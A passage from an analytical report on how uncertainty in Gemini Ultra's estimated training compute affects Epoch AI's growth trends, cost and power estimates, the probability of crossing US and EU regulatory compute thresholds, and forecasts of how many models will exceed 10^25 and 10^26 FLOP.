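Epoch took the close match as evidence that its growth rate was accurate, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because Epoch had fitted the rate to models released up to May 2024, including GPT-4 and Ultra. When Epoch used only models from before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, which it defines as the ten largest by training compute at the time of release. Growth of 3 to 7 times a year would put the largest model of December 2023 anywhere from 1.4×10^25 to 2.8×10^26 FLOP. Epoch says this is still reasonably consistent with Ultra, but the range is wide enough to be consistent with nearly every serious estimate of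 Ultra's compute.

The yearly growth rate between two models is:

growth rate = (later compute / earlier compute)^(1 / years between them)

Ultra came out 3.5 years after GPT-3 and 1.2 years before Grok-3, which Epoch puts at 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Here is how the two rates change with the figure for Ultra, including the 9×10^25 that Epoch reportedly used in early 2024:

| Ultra's training compute | GPT-3 to Ultra | Ultra to Grok-3 |
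|---|---|---|
| 2.5×10^25 FLOP | 3.5 times a year | 11.3 times a year |
| 5×10^25 FLOP | 4.3 times a year | 6.3 times a year |
| 7×10^25 FLOP | 4.7 times a year | 4.8 times a year |
| 9×10^25 FLOP | 5.1 times a year | 3.9 times a year |

Growth in training compute seems to have sped up after Ultra under Epoch's current figure, but slowed down under its earlier one. With SemiAnalysis's figure of 7×10^25, the rate barely changes. The growth between Ultra and Grok-3 is therefore weak evidence of a change in the trend, especially since Grok-3's compute is also an estimate.

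An error in Ultra's compute affects a growth rate less when the rate is measured over a longer period. If the compute is off by a factor of f, an annual growth rate measured over t years is off by a factor of f^(1/t). Replacing 5×10^25 with 9×10^25, a factor of 1.8, changes the rate by 18% over 3.5 years and by 63% over 1.2 years. Extrapolation enlarges the error, and when a line from GPT-3 through Ultra is extended three years past Ultra, the two figures lead to projections that differ by a factor of three.

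Epoch's main growth rates are much less sensitive to this estimate because they come from fitting a line through many models. Cottier and colleagues counted 41 frontier models between October 2015 and the end of 2023. If 41 models were spread evenly over that period, raising the last one from 5×10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP would increase the fitted growth rate by only about 1%. Other choices, such as which models to include, matter more. Epoch AI found that frontier compute had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, but only 3.3 a year when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were included. These two game-playing systems from 2017 used far more compute than anything before them.

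The trend has also held with newer models included. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020.

Ultra's estimated training compute was so large that Epoch checked whether Google had started scaling faster. The training compute of Google's top models had grown 4.9 times a year since 2012, with a 90% interval of 3.8 to 6.1. Epoch compared this steady trend with two alternatives, one in which the growth rate changed at some date and one that also allowed a sudden jump. Both alternatives fit the data better, even after a penalty for their extra complexity. But when Epoch fitted each version to nine tenths of the data and used it to predict the rest, the steady trend did slightly better. The alternatives also gave conflicting estimates of recent growth, one slower than the steady rate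 (3.5 times a year) and one faster (5.2). Epoch concluded that there was no decisive evidence of a speed-up.

This test couldn't have detected a speed-up that began with Ultra, because Epoch required at least ten models on each side of any break. The break was in January 2018 in both alternatives. Determining whether growth sped up with Ultra would require reliable compute figures for several more Google models, and Google hasn't disclosed those figures.

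Epoch AI advises keeping imputed figures out of studies of scores and compute. Its database records how it estimated each model's compute, so researchers can filter out the imputed figures.

These figures can also distort a trend over time. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year while compute stayed the same, someone using last year's curve would conclude that compute had tripled. Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so the effect is substantial.

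### Cost and power

Published cost and power figures for Ultra depend on the same guesses about hardware. Cottier and colleagues got their $30 million by estimating that each TPU v4 cost Google about $5,000, then adding servers and networking. They counted only the value this hardware lost during training, and added the cost of electricity. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index used cloud rental prices instead and got about $191 million, or $1.40 per chip-hour for 57,000 chips over 100 days. Cloud prices usually give about twice the amortized cost, and the gap is probably wider for Ultra because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a chip seller's markup. Both cost estimates rise in proportion to training time, but the power needed depends only on the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Ultra's cluster needed about 35 MW, the most of any model they studied. Assuming that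 power needs grow 2.2 times a year from there, they project a 1 GW training run in 2028. If Google used 77,000 chips instead of 57,000, the same trend would reach 1 GW about five months sooner.

### The legal thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or rule treats a model differently. Outside estimates like Epoch's became politically interesting because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the EU AI Act set one of 10^25. Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* describes what each required. In the US, developers had to tell the government about models above the threshold and show how they had tested them. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, test their models, secure them against attack and disclose their energy use.

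Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also estimated the cost of reaching each threshold with Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, and adding 50% for bugs and failed runs, he got about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included models from 12 developers, among them Aramco, Huawei and Mistral.

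On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had set the American threshold. The Biden administration had also used 10^26 in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department abandoned that May. California adopted the same number in a 2025 law on frontier models. The EU's obligations for models above 10^25 took effect in August 2025.

Epoch's best estimate is half the American threshold and five times the European one. To estimate the probability that Ultra crossed each threshold, we can assume that the true value follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 5×10^25. Its logarithm then follows a bell curve, so Ultra's compute is as likely to be half the estimate or less as double or more.

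A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. If the estimate is accurate within a factor of 3, the standard deviation is log10(3) / 1.645, or 0.29. The distance from 5×10^25 to 10^26 is log10(2), or 0.30, which is 1.04 standard deviations. The chance of being at least that far above the center is 15%. Here are the results for all three of the factors in Epoch's confidence labels:

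| Accurate within (90% interval) | Chance that Ultra exceeded 10^26 FLOP | Chance that it was below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 1% |
| 10 times | 31% | 13% |
| 31 times | 37% | 22% |

Ultra's official label corresponds to the last row, but the hardware evidence makes errors that large hard to believe, so the first row is more realistic. To stay below 10^25 FLOP, Google would have had to run 57,000 chips for only a month at 24% utilization. To exceed 10^26 at 40% utilization, it would have needed 77,000 chips for four and a half months, or 57,000 for about six, which is long but not absurd.

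The chance that Ultra exceeded 10^26 depends even more on the central estimate than on the width of the interval. If the interval stays at a factor of 3, moving the center to 9×10^25 raises the chance from 15% to 44%. The hardware calculation alone gives about 8% if training took one to six months and 19% if it took three to six. Under all of these assumptions, Ultra probably stayed below the American threshold and almost certainly exceeded the European one.

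These are probabilities for outsiders. Google knows how much compute it used, and a regulator could ask.

### Forecasts of the first crossing

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing fourfold each year. This forecast hardly depends on the estimate for Ultra. At that growth rate, models would pass 10^26 FLOP in June 2024 if we start from Ultra's 5×10^25 FLOP, or around the end of April if we start from GPT-4. If Ultra had used 9×10^25 FLOP, the projected date would be January 2024.

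Epoch's first entry above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3 on 17 February 2025, so the forecast missed by seven weeks. The trend was more accurate on scale than on timing. Extended from GPT-3 to that date, it gives 2×10^26 FLOP with growth of 4x per year and 6×10^26 with growth of 5x per year, and Epoch's figure for Grok-3 falls between the two. There is also some chance that Ultra had crossed the threshold before the forecast was made.

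In another forecast, Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), 32 forecasters gave a 90% chance that the government would deem some model to have used at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, presumably because Trump that day revoked the executive order requiring companies to report such models to the government. The forecast therefore counted as neither right nor wrong. The forecasters may well have been right about the compute, but an Epoch estimate for Ultra or Grok-3 couldn't have settled the question because it required a government judgment.

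RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) applies a different rule to the next threshold, 10^27 FLOP. It covers models at or above that threshold published before June 2027, and uses developers' statements where they exist and Epoch's estimates otherwise, regardless of the estimates' confidence labels. An estimate as uncertain as Ultra's could therefore determine the outcome.

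A trend line drawn from GPT-3 through Ultra reaches 10^27 FLOP in December 2025 with Epoch's current figure for Ultra, or in June 2025 with the earlier one. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, both predictions were wrong. A year after the later date, the largest run known to Epoch was still Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Either compute for the largest runs has grown more slowly, or developers have stopped revealing enough for Epoch to notice the larger runs.

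### Forecasts of how many models will cross

Regulators also need to know how many models they will have to deal with. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the cumulative totals. These are their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
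| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They first project the total compute available for AI, growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and assign 30–40% of it to training released models. They then assume that the largest run each year uses 5–50% of this training compute, and divide it among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023.

Ultra is the largest 2023 model in the forecast. At 5×10^25 FLOP, it accounts for 37% of the 1.35×10^26 FLOP that Kumar and Manning count for that year. If its compute were 9×10^25 FLOP, its share would be 51%, just outside the range they assume for later years. The 2023 total would also be 30% higher. At a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, that is only about two months of growth, so the forecast for 2028 would hardly change.

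The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was consistent with the forecast in mid-2025. Epoch AI's list had 33 at that point, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models also exceeded the threshold. The list still had 33 models in November 2026, with none newer than mid-2025, so it can't be used to check the forecast for 2026.

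The number of models above 10^26 looks low. Epoch's list had two models with estimates that high, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch later added Grok 4. Three models would be at the very bottom of the interval for the end of 2025, though some models without estimates may also exceed 10^26.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that there would be about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. For the later date, its conservative scenario had about 10 and its aggressive one about 80. Ultra has even less effect on this projection, which starts from the cost of leading computer clusters in early 2025 and the performance of the H100, and includes Ultra only as one of many models in the historical trends. Epoch also tested the method by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and was off by 5 models on average across four thresholds.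 Ultra came out in 2023, so it was not part of that test.

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models stayed within 10^26 FLOP supports the lower end of these forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute used for the company's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). He said some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier of capabilities. A commenter replying to backslashN had guessed 3×10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, at least three times too high for any that the statement covers. If other leading developers are similar, far fewer models than expected will have crossed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026.

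A regulator could instead set a threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of one tenth of the largest run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But the threshold would then depend heavily on the estimate for a single model. After Ultra's release, it would have been 5×10^24 FLOP with Epoch's current estimate and 9×10^24 with its earlier one, so whether it captured a model between those two figures would have depended on a guess about Google's hardware.
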